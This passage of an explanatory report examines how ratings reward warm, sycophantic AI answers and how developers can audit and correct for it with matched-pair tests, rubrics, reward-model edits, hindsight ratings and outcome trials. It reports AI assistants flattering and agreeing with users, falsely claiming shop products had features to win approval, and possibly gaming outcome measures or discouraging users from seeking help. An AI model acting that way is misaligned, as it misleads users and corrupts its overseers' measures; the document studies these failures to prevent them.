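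Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, provide evidence that a reply's manner can have value of its own. They took replies that told people they were in the wrong in a quarrel and had language models make the wording more receptive. A receptive reply acknowledges the other person's view and looks for common ground without changing its judgement. Two hundred participants then compared the originals with rewrites that kept the verdict.

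Participants rated the rewrites of human comments 1.50 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale, and thought the person in the quarrel would be more likely to listen to them. The gain was slightly larger (1.66 points) among participants who agreed that the person was in the wrong, so sympathy with that person's case did not cause it. The gain was only 0.13 points for model-written replies, which were already more receptive.

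These are predictions about whether people would listen, and nobody checked whether they did. The rewrites may also have been more fluent. Cheng and colleagues found no significant effect of tone on quality ratings, but they compared friendly wording with machine-like wording, and each participant saw only one reply. Showing that one has understood the other side may matter more than sounding friendly.

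Style control can also leave the harm in place. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 raters preferred the kind, mistaken answer about antibiotics, which gave it a lead of 0.41. If that answer was one standard deviation warmer and γ is 0.4, the correction removes almost the whole lead, but this leaves the false answer about level with the true one when it should be far behind. Adjusting for warmth doesn't give raters the medical knowledge they lacked, or remove the advantage an answer gets from agreeing.

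Warmth can also make a model agree more with the user. Isley and colleagues compared how much blame a model assigned when the user told the story and when a neutral narrator did. On their scale, 0.5 means no difference on average, and higher scores mean that the model sided more with the user. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's score rose from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models first wrote an answer and then revised only its manner, the scores were 0.48 and 0.50, and the answers still became much more receptive.

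### Matched pairs

An auditor can separate the effect of tone from that of content by comparing ratings of answers that differ in only one of them. The question about antibiotics needs four answers: warm and right, warm and wrong, cool and right, and cool and wrong. The difference in ratings between warm and cool answers with the same advice measures the effect of tone, while the difference between right and wrong answers in the same tone reflects both how well raters can detect the error and how much they care about it.

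Suppose the warm version wins 60 percent of the first comparisons and the correct version wins 70 percent of the second. In log-odds, warmth adds 0.41 and accuracy adds 0.85. If the two effects are additive, the cool, correct answer should have an advantage of 0.44 over the warm, wrong one and win about 61 percent of the time. If it wins less often, warmth is also making the error harder to see or easier to forgive.

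The same pairs can test a reward model. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made 100 pairs of answers for each of five features, including length, vagueness and sycophancy. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to make a plainer one, so that both answers in the pair showed the effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair.

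Human raters and reward models each chose the sycophantic version about half the time. Language models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time, so replacing human raters with such judges could make the problem worse. But the human raters had to justify their choices in detail, which may have made them more careful than someone clicking a heart.

Rewriting can change more than the auditor intended. In a larger set of rewritten comments, Isley and colleagues found that 2.1 percent did not keep their verdict. Automatic measures of sycophancy are not safe to rely on either. Four common indicators, based on features such as validation and positivity, scored the receptive rewrites as more sycophantic even though the rewrites still told people they were wrong. A developer who used such a score as the style feature in the formula would penalise tactful criticism.

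### A planted misunderstanding

Matched pairs can also test whether sounding attentive hides a failure to understand. Suppose the person with the cold asks whether leftover antibiotics would help. One answer expresses sympathy about the miserable week, mentions the pills from last winter, and explains how to check whether old medicine has expired. Everything in it is true, but it addresses whether the pills are still usable instead of whether they would help. A plain version makes the same mistake without the sympathy or the repeated details. Two more answers, one attentive and one plain, address the question the person asked.

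The key result is how far the rating falls when the assistant misreads the request. Suppose the plain answer's rating falls from 5.5 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale, while the attentive answer's falls from 6.0 to 5.0. Attentive wording has then cut the penalty for misunderstanding from 2.5 points to 1.0, hiding 60 percent of it. If both ratings fell by 2.5 points, raters would still like the attentive manner, but it would not be hiding the mistake.

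The planted answers must misread the question only slightly. Hosking and colleagues' annotators correctly marked answers to a completely different question as irrelevant, so almost any raters would pass a test that used crude misreadings. The planted answers should also be rare, or raters will start looking for them.

Who does the rating also matters. The person who wrote the request may be the best judge of whether the assistant understood it, since only they know for certain what they meant. Annotators reading a stranger's message may misread it the same way the assistant did.

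The closest published experiment seems to be Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance*, which asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. The experiment varied polish and factual accuracy, but not attentiveness or whether the answer misread the request. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a similar test for reward models, which adds a sycophantic phrase to answers that raters rejected and checks whether the model still ranks them lower.

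### Asking separate questions

A developer could ask raters separately how warm an answer is, whether it is correct and whether the assistant understood the request. In the two long trials described earlier, relationship-seeking did not raise ratings on a separate question about helpfulness, but sycophancy did.

An auditor can test whether raters confuse warmth with correctness by changing one thing about an answer and seeing which ratings change. This matched-pair test is a better check than a high correlation between the two ratings, which doesn't prove confusion because careful answers may really be both warm and correct. The figures below are invented and given in points on a seven-point scale.

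| Change to the answer | Warmth | Correctness | Understood the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add sympathetic wording | +1.5 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Remove a medical error | +0.2 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Answer the question actually asked | +0.1 | +0.4 | +1.3 |

If raters judged each question separately, the only large numbers would be on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Here, adding sympathy raises the correctness rating half as much as removing an error does, which is the halo effect. If removing the error had barely changed the correctness rating, the problem would instead be that raters didn't know enough to spot the error, and rewording the questions would not help.

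Developers can design the questions so that raters are less likely to mistake warmth for correctness or understanding. One group could judge the correctness of responses with the sympathy removed, while another rates the warmth of the originals. To check understanding, developers could have raters write down what the user wanted and what the assistant seems to have thought the user wanted, then compare the two answers, rather than asking raters directly whether the assistant understood. These methods take time, so they suit paid annotators better than users with a thumbs-up button.

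### Expert raters and written rubrics

A doctor or pharmacist would reject the advice about antibiotics however kindly the assistant put it. Experts can also catch a false claim immediately, whereas a delayed rating from the user helps only if the user has since discovered the error. But experts are expensive, and their knowledge doesn't make them immune to the halo effect. They may also undervalue reassurance that a frightened patient needs.

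In November 2025, Arena introduced a leaderboard based on the 5.5 percent of prompts that it judged to be at expert level. This selects difficult questions but not necessarily qualified voters, since someone who asks a technical question about a blood test may be a doctor or a worried patient copying from a letter.

Rubrics break a judgement into written criteria. For the question about antibiotics, the criteria might include saying that antibiotics don't treat colds, explaining when to see a doctor and acknowledging that the person feels miserable. The developer can then see how much each criterion counts. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a rubric of 329 items from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave. They scored excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback as separate items, so a developer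 can discourage both.

The researchers had language models score answers on 89 of the items and rank the same answers overall, then estimated how much weight each item had in the rankings. When Gemma 3 12B did the ranking, sycophancy had a positive weight, although the constitution it was following discourages sycophancy. An ordinary reward model would have learned the same preference invisibly, but the rubric let the researchers see the weight and replace it with a penalty.

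In a test of the penalty, models trained with it graded a text after the user had said they liked or disliked it. The stronger the penalty, the less the grade depended on the user's opinion. This also held for arguments, although the training had used only poems and mathematical solutions. Some dependence remained, partly because the grader used to score sycophancy was imprecise. That grader compared each answer with new answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion, so it didn't penalise a model for agreeing with someone it would have agreed with anyway.

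In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues added gender bias to the preference labels. Standard reward models passed the bias on to the models they trained, but the rubric mostly did not, because none of its items could directly reward stereotypical jobs. Leaving warmth out of a rubric might likewise limit how much a reward model learns raters' preference for it, unless another item acts as a substitute for warmth.

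AI produced the rankings in these experiments, though the same method could use human rankings. The researchers also selected only from existing answers. Under heavier training, a model might learn to satisfy the rubric's item about acknowledging feelings with a stock sentence, or exploit something the rubric leaves out.

### Correcting a reward model

Developers can also correct an existing reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained theirs on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had more of an unwanted feature, such as vagueness or flattery. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the final layer, which turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. It checks which features most affect the scores in a new set of answers, then reduces the influence of those features. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) used a reward split into separate parts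 to train five assistants to resist pressure from users.

| Correction | Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training pairs | Disagreement with human raters, average of five features | 39.4% | 32.5% |
| Extra training pairs | Disagreement with human raters about sycophancy | 40.6% | 44.4% |
| Edited final layer | Right choices on RM-Bench-Hard, a test of bias | 52.5% | 60.8% |
| Edited final layer | Right choices when style conflicts with voters' preference | 32.8% | 50.8% |
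| Edited final layer | Right choices on JudgeBiasBench, another test of bias | 67.0% | 73.9% |
| Split reward | Llama-3.1-8B's rate of sycophancy when a prompt suggests a wrong answer | 71.5% | 55.0% |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increase in disagreement about sycophancy to overcorrection. Before the extra training, their reward models already chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did. But if a correction is meant to stop rewarding flattery that raters like, it should cause some disagreement with raters when it works. Agreement with human choices therefore can't show whether this correction was good for users.

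Editing the final layer improved the reward model's accuracy most where style and voters' preferences conflicted, but only from well below chance to about chance, so the model stopped following style without becoming good at recognising the better answer. Liu and colleagues also trained two small assistants with one of the edited reward models. Training with the original model raised the assistants' sycophancy scores from 0.06 to 0.08 and 0.11, while training with the edited one lowered them to 0.04 and 0.03. An independent AI judge rated the quality of their answers about as high or higher with the edited model. Sycophancy was rare in these assistants from the start, so this was not a demanding test.

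With the split reward, all five assistants improved by about 16 or 17 percentage points on factual multiple-choice questions that suggested a wrong answer. This result is more impressive because the training had included no such questions. But Llama still had a sycophancy rate of 55 percent. In a test of feedback, it also became slightly harsher on work that users said was their own, so a correction can be too weak in one respect and too strong in another.

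Agreement seems harder to correct than simpler features of style. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a reward model's internal activity that separated, for example, hedged answers from confident ones, and removed it. This worked for hedging and length. When reward models chose the best of 64 answers to new arithmetic questions, the correction almost eliminated the link between length and score, and accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent.

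This method did not work for agreement. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favoured it between 24 and 63 percent of the time, even on questions that they otherwise got right. Removing the direction for agreement also made them less likely to agree with users who were correct. Fein and colleagues did not test warmth. Friendly phrases may be as easy to remove as hedging, but a tendency to take the user's side is probably harder to remove.

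A more elaborate correction did better in a narrower test. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) reports an experiment that varied how often the answer that agreed with the user was also correct, which is the kind of change that makes a useful proxy fail during training. The corrected reward model stayed within 0.05 of ideal performance throughout, while the ordinary one was sometimes more than 0.15 away. The experiment used question templates rather than real conversations.

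Correcting for one feature can also push training towards another. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, designed not to favour long answers, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Similarly, if kind phrases no longer raise its ratings, an assistant might learn to repeat the user's details back to them or agree more instead. To catch this, a developer would need to repeat the matched-pair tests on the newly trained assistant's answers and include cues that the correction didn't target.

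## Ways to train and test on results instead of impressions

Even a well-corrected rating records only what someone thought of an answer. A developer can also measure what happened to the user afterwards. Schools and clinics have collected both ratings and outcomes for decades, and their data give some idea of how often the two agree.

### Teachers' ratings and students' results

In *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010), Carrell and West studied 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to teachers at random in compulsory courses, so strong students can't pick the popular teachers. In introductory calculus, all classes have the same syllabus and exams, and each teacher marks particular questions for every class, so a lenient marker can't favour their own students. Carrell and West compared how each teacher's students did in calculus with how they did in later compulsory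 courses that depend on it, including engineering.

Teachers with higher ratings tended to get better results in their own course (a rank correlation of 0.36) but worse results in the later ones (−0.31). The teacher whose students did worst later on ranked sixth in the ratings and seventh for results in calculus itself, so the first exam was no better than the ratings at predicting how those students would do.

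Carrell and West can only speculate about the cause. Every teacher saw the exam in advance, and the less experienced ones, whose students scored higher, may have taught more narrowly to it. The effects were also small. A teacher one standard deviation better than average raised a student's marks by only about 5 percent of a standard deviation. The negative link between ratings and later results was clearly significant for three of the six rating questions and borderline for the others.

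*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 149 physics students at Harvard, who were randomly divided into two groups. One group listened to a polished lecture, while the other tried the problems in small teams before seeing the solutions. The groups swapped methods in the next lesson. Everyone received the same handouts and solutions. Students who had tried the problems scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on a test straight after class than those who had heard the lecture, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower.

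In interviews, most students called the active lessons disjointed and frustrating. Deslauriers and colleagues think students took the smoothness of the lecture as a sign of learning and their own struggle as a sign of failure. Students who already knew more physics were better judges of what they had learned. An assistant that asks users to attempt a problem first could get lower ratings for the same reason, while one that explains everything smoothly could get higher ratings and teach less.

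*Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a similar gap over whole courses. In classes with a lot of group work, 67.5 percent of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 percent in classes with little. But this bias doesn't always appear. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt that they learned more in the active sessions, perhaps because several years of study had made them better at judging. Deslauriers also told Harvard's news site that overall ratings rose in the courses his team had converted to active learning. Those students had a whole course to see their results.

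### What rapport with a therapist predicts

Ratings of rapport predict outcomes better in therapy. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies, covering more than 30,000 patients, of the alliance, which is how well patient and therapist work together. An influential definition divides it into agreement on goals, agreement on the tasks of the therapy, and a personal bond. Patients with a stronger alliance tended to have better outcomes (a correlation of 0.278), and only 2 percent of the studies found the reverse. The correlation was almost the same in 23 studies of therapy over the internet.

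A correlation of this size means the alliance accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in outcomes. If both measures are normally distributed and we pick two patients at random, the one with the stronger alliance will have the better outcome about 59 percent of the time. The alliance is therefore useful for predicting which of two patients will do better, but the prediction will often be wrong.

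Some of the correlation may arise because patients who improve early come to think better of their therapist. However, *Psychotherapy Works* reports that therapists who build better alliances on average also get somewhat better results. Early improvement in a few patients can't easily explain a difference between therapists, though more effective methods might lead to both better results and better alliances.

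Such ratings may be less useful when a developer trains an assistant on them. The questionnaires cover more than warmth. Patients answering an item such as "We agree on what is important for me to work on" report something they know at first hand, which users don't do when they put a heart on a chatbot's message. The therapists in these studies were also trying to treat their patients, not to maximise a questionnaire score. Training an assistant on the score would favour any behaviour that raised it, so the correlation might not last.

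Evidence from software is weaker. According to *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?*, the link between alliance and clinical results is unclear for mental health apps that people use without a therapist. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that people who reported a stronger alliance with a chatbot used it more often, but frequent use doesn't show that they benefited.

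In *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention*, Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues (2026) measured both alliance and distress in 117 adults with a recent cancer diagnosis. Participants used a relaxation app with a scripted chatbot, Lumy, designed to build a bond through empathetic phrases and praise. After four weeks, users rated the bond at 4.04 out of 5, agreement on goals at 3.46 and agreement on tasks at 2.79.

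Users who reported more agreement on tasks or goals tended to be less distressed at week ten, even after the researchers adjusted for initial distress, age, sex and expectations. The correlation with distress was −0.20 for tasks, −0.19 for goals and −0.10 for the bond, and the last could be due to chance. The correlations are too close to show that the bond matters less, and so many users rated the bond near the top of the scale that any link would be hard to detect. Still, a developer who trained only on the bond would be using the part of the alliance with the weakest evidence of benefit in this study.

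### Measuring what users gain

The right outcome measure for an assistant depends on what the user wants. If the user wants working code, developers can run it. If the user wants to understand a subject, developers can test what the user knows without the answer in view. They can also count the mistakes that someone has to correct later. For conversations about personal problems, they can ask users about their wellbeing some weeks later, as Schläpfer and colleagues did with distress.

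Suppose a hospital letter tells a patient that her kidneys are working less well than before. It advises her to stop taking ibuprofen, have another blood test in two weeks, and seek urgent help if she starts passing much less urine. She asks an assistant to explain the letter. An explanation that dwells on how common such results are might earn a high rating but still leave her thinking the second test is optional.

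To find out, a developer could randomly assign 600 patients with letters like this to a warmer or a plainer version of the assistant. Straight after the conversation, each patient rates the explanation. Then, without the letter or the chat in view, they answer four questions. Three ask what the letter said, and the fourth asks them to use it, perhaps by choosing a headache remedy from a list that includes ibuprofen under a brand name. Patients also say how sure they are, because someone who is sure of a wrong answer is less likely to check with a pharmacist. The later measures come from a check of appointments after two weeks and a questionnaire after a month. These results are invented:

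| Measure | Warmer version | Plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the explanation (1 to 7) | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Correct answers out of four | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Had the blood test on time | 71% | 80% |
| Someone later had to correct a misunderstanding | 18% | 11% |
| Worry after a month (0 to 10) | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Users rated the warmer version higher, although they understood less and more of them missed the blood test. They also worried less, but that may not be a benefit, since people can be calm because they understand the letter or because they wrongly think it doesn't matter. The developer therefore has to read the worry score alongside the quiz score. With 300 patients in each group, the nine-point difference in how many had the blood test has a margin of error of about seven points, so the plainer version is probably better, but its advantage could be small.

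One patient's result is weak evidence about one explanation, because people miss blood tests for many reasons. To train on such results, a developer would probably fit a model that predicts the patient's quiz score from the conversation, and use the prediction as the reward. The prediction is based on better information than a heart is, but it is still a proxy, and an assistant could learn to exploit its errors too.

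### Rating advice after seeing the consequences

Developers can also keep human ratings but collect them after the consequences are known. People who rate advice before acting on it have to predict how it will turn out, and the advice influences their prediction. An assistant can therefore raise its rating by making them too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove this incentive by showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate. The outcome can be computed from the user's decision and the facts, without the assistant's claims, so exaggeration doesn't improve the simulated outcome.

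Their main test was a simulated shop. The assistant could see the prices and features of three products, but the shopper had to ask about them. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution, for example. The researchers scored the shopper's real benefit as −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product. A larger language model played the shopper, the rater and the simulator, and supplied 10,000 comparisons for training.

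When small Llama models were trained on immediate ratings, shoppers' satisfaction rose but their real benefit fell below zero. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed that two of the products had 8K resolution, while the version trained on hindsight ratings told the shopper that none did.

Liang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of training on 200 people, who had shopping requirements to meet and questions to choose from. Participants rated the assistant after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement and could return it, and participants rated the assistant again at the end.

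| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first ratings would have thought the two assistants about equally good. The hindsight version scored almost as well on immediate satisfaction and far better on everything else. The benefits extended beyond shopping but were smaller there. On a set of tests for false statements, the original model scored 0.44, the hindsight version 0.50 and the version trained on immediate ratings 0.43. Sycophancy barely changed with either method.

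Shopping suits this method because a buyer soon finds out whether a television has 8K resolution. Participants who bought nothing received no new information, so those the assistant had wrongly discouraged from buying a suitable product had no reason to lower their rating. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences are harder to simulate.

### What waiting can't reveal

A real delay works only if people discover their mistakes in the meantime. Suppose users rate mistaken advice 6 out of 7 while they believe it and 2 once they know it was wrong, and rate good advice 5.5 whenever someone asks. If a share d of them have discovered the mistake by the time they rate it, the average rating of the mistaken advice is:

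6 − 4d

This falls below 5.5 only when d is more than one in eight. Asking later would therefore correct the ranking for a television that lacks a feature, since most buyers notice. It probably wouldn't correct the ranking for the leftover antibiotics, because hardly anyone would discover that mistake. Claude users who had adopted false beliefs likewise gave above-average ratings.

For hidden mistakes, the information raters get before they answer matters more than how long they wait, so simulated hindsight can do better than real hindsight if it includes the right facts. If raters see only that the person took the pills and recovered, they will reward the bad advice. If they also see that the cold would have cleared up just as quickly without the pills, they have a reason to mark the advice down. The developer then depends on the simulator's medical accuracy. If the simulator makes the same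 mistake as the user, its output will confirm the mistake.

### Rewarding whole conversations

Ratings of single replies can discourage useful questions. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, dealt with this by rewarding each reply for where the conversation goes next. A language model with a hidden goal, such as producing a particular article, plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward for a reply is the average, over several such continuations, of:

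task success − length penalty + engagement score

Task success compares the final result with a reference, for example by running the code. Another language model supplies the engagement score.

In one example, a user asked for code to split a text file into words. One possible reply was a complete program that made several wrong assumptions, and another asked what the user wanted. A language model judging immediate helpfulness rated the program higher. The whole-conversation reward was much higher for the question, because the user's answer led to code that worked.

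The researchers trained a small Llama model this way and compared it with the original and with a version instructed to ask questions.

| Result with simulated users | Original | Told to ask questions | Trained on whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of document to the target | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passed its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct mathematics answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
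| Engagement score in document writing | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Task success improved on all three tasks, so the simulated users got more of what they wanted. But in document writing, the engagement score rose by about half compared with the instructed version, while similarity to the target rose by only 5 percent. The reward included engagement, which is also an impression, even when a language model produces the score.

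On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53 percent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 percent. But it also asked some unnecessary questions, and directly answered only 72 percent of clear ones, down from 90 percent. By contrast, training on hearts made Meta's chatbot ask fewer questions.

Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Users of the trained model were 17.6 percent more satisfied and finished 10.4 percent faster than users of the original model. One user of the original model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". The time saved doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but participants rated the quality of their own documents, and those who enjoyed the collaboration may have rated their work more highly.

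### Cost, privacy and teaching to the test

Measuring outcomes well requires many people. In the example of the hospital letter, a warmer explanation that cut the share of patients having their blood test from 80 to 77 percent would matter if millions used it. A developer would need about 2,900 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop.

Many participants will also drop out. Of the 277 app users whose records Schläpfer and colleagues examined, 160 lacked the later data needed for the analysis. Those 160 resembled the others at the start, but some may have stopped because the app wasn't helping. If mostly unhappy users leave, the remaining results will overstate the benefit.

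A model may also be updated before follow-up is finished. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks, and the cancer study measured distress after ten weeks. Simulations and comprehension tests given right after a conversation are much faster, but both can miss what happens weeks later. A developer could use these quick tests to screen each new version, and use longer trials to check whether the quick tests still predict long-term results.

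Finding out whether someone had a blood test or is still anxious requires collecting more sensitive information than a thumbs-up. A limited study of volunteers who agree to share this information raises fewer privacy problems than routinely monitoring every user. But volunteers may be healthier, or more comfortable with technology, than the people who most need help with a hospital letter.

Assistants can also learn to game an outcome measure, as teachers can when they know what is on the exam. An assistant trained on the patient quiz might drill the four answers and neglect the rest of the letter. If an assistant discouraged people from talking to a pharmacist, the count of later corrections would fall because nobody would notice the mistakes.

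Carrell and West cite a proposal to write new questions for each exam so that teachers can't coach students on the old ones. Similarly, in the study by Deslauriers and colleagues, the person who wrote the tests worked from a list of learning goals without seeing the lesson materials, and the teachers did not see the tests. For the hospital letter, a clinician could write new questions from each letter without reading the assistant's explanation.

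### Limiting how much warmth counts

A developer who still wants to reward warmth can limit its influence. Meta gave predicted hearts a small weight alongside helpfulness and safety. Han and colleagues report that trying several weights and comparing the results was effective in limiting over-optimisation. They also proposed, but did not test, a stricter method that rewards predicted hearts only in answers with a high helpfulness score. They expected this method to allow a goodbye when the user wants to leave but not in every message.

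The difference matters most when the assistant has not managed to write an answer that is both kind and right. These invented scores are for the question about antibiotics:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Warmth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Kind and mistaken | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Kind and correct | 1.9 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

Adding the scores selects the kind, correct answer when all three answers are available, but the mistaken one when only the first two are. If the developer instead discards any answer that is clearly less helpful than the best, then picks the warmest of those left, the selected answer is correct in both cases.

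The cut-off has to be relative to the best answer to the same question, because reward model scores have no zero point. A developer might keep answers that score within 0.2 of the best. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators would prefer the best answer to one scoring 0.2 lower only about 55 percent of the time, so users would lose little if they got the warmer one instead.

Capping the reward for warmth gives similar protection. If the bonus runs from 0 to 0.2, an answer that scores more than 0.2 below another on helpfulness can't beat it overall, however warm it is. A small weight without a cap protects less, because the assistant can keep adding warmth until the bonus outweighs a mistake.

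A cap on an engagement score has to be low to be useful. Wu and colleagues capped theirs at 1, which was also the most a correct mathematics solution could earn. Under the formula they give, an engaging conversation that ended in a wrong answer could score as well as a dull one of the same length that ended in the right answer.

Neither a check nor a cap helps if the helpfulness score is wrong. If the kind, mistaken answer fooled annotators, it may pass the check and then beat other answers because of its warmth. For medical questions, a comprehension test or an expert's judgement would be a safer check than another general preference score.

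Developers can also stop training early, ideally at the peak that Gao and colleagues found, before true quality starts to fall. To find the peak, they need a measure that is not part of the reward, such as the patient quiz. There is a useful peak only if quality rises at first. In the simulated shop, real benefit fell steadily when models trained on immediate ratings. Stopping early would have reduced the damage, but not training on those ratings at all would have been better.

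### Tests that can block a release

Tests of the finished model can catch problems that remain after training, if a bad result can stop the release. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases. Its research on emotional reliance was not part of the release process.

After withdrawing the update, the company promised to consider blocking a release over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality. It said rough measurements or testers' judgement could be grounds for this, even when trials with users looked good. Under that rule, the testers who thought the April model seemed slightly off could have outweighed the users who liked it.

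OpenAI also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, but it did not name a score that would block a release, and it made no equally specific promise about emotional reliance. Without a published threshold, a company under pressure to ship a popular model can see the result first and then decide that it is good enough. Outsiders can check such a promise only if they know the threshold, the result and what the company then did.

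Developers can test every candidate model for sycophancy by asking the same questions with and without a user's mistaken opinion and counting how often the answer changes to match it. Detecting a rise in that rate from 10 to 12 percent takes about 3,800 questions per version, but software can ask and grade them. A second test should check for coldness, since instructions that made recent models less sycophantic also made most of them fail more often to give support.

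Emotional reliance is harder to test before a release. Simulated conversations can show whether a model discourages users from logging off or seeing friends, but not whether real people will come to depend on it. In the four-week trial of relationship-seeking models, most of the rise in sadness at saying goodbye came in the last week, so a shorter trial would have missed it. Before releasing a new model to everyone, a developer could give it to a small random group for a month, keep a similar group on the old one, and then compare how both groups cope with a few days without their model.
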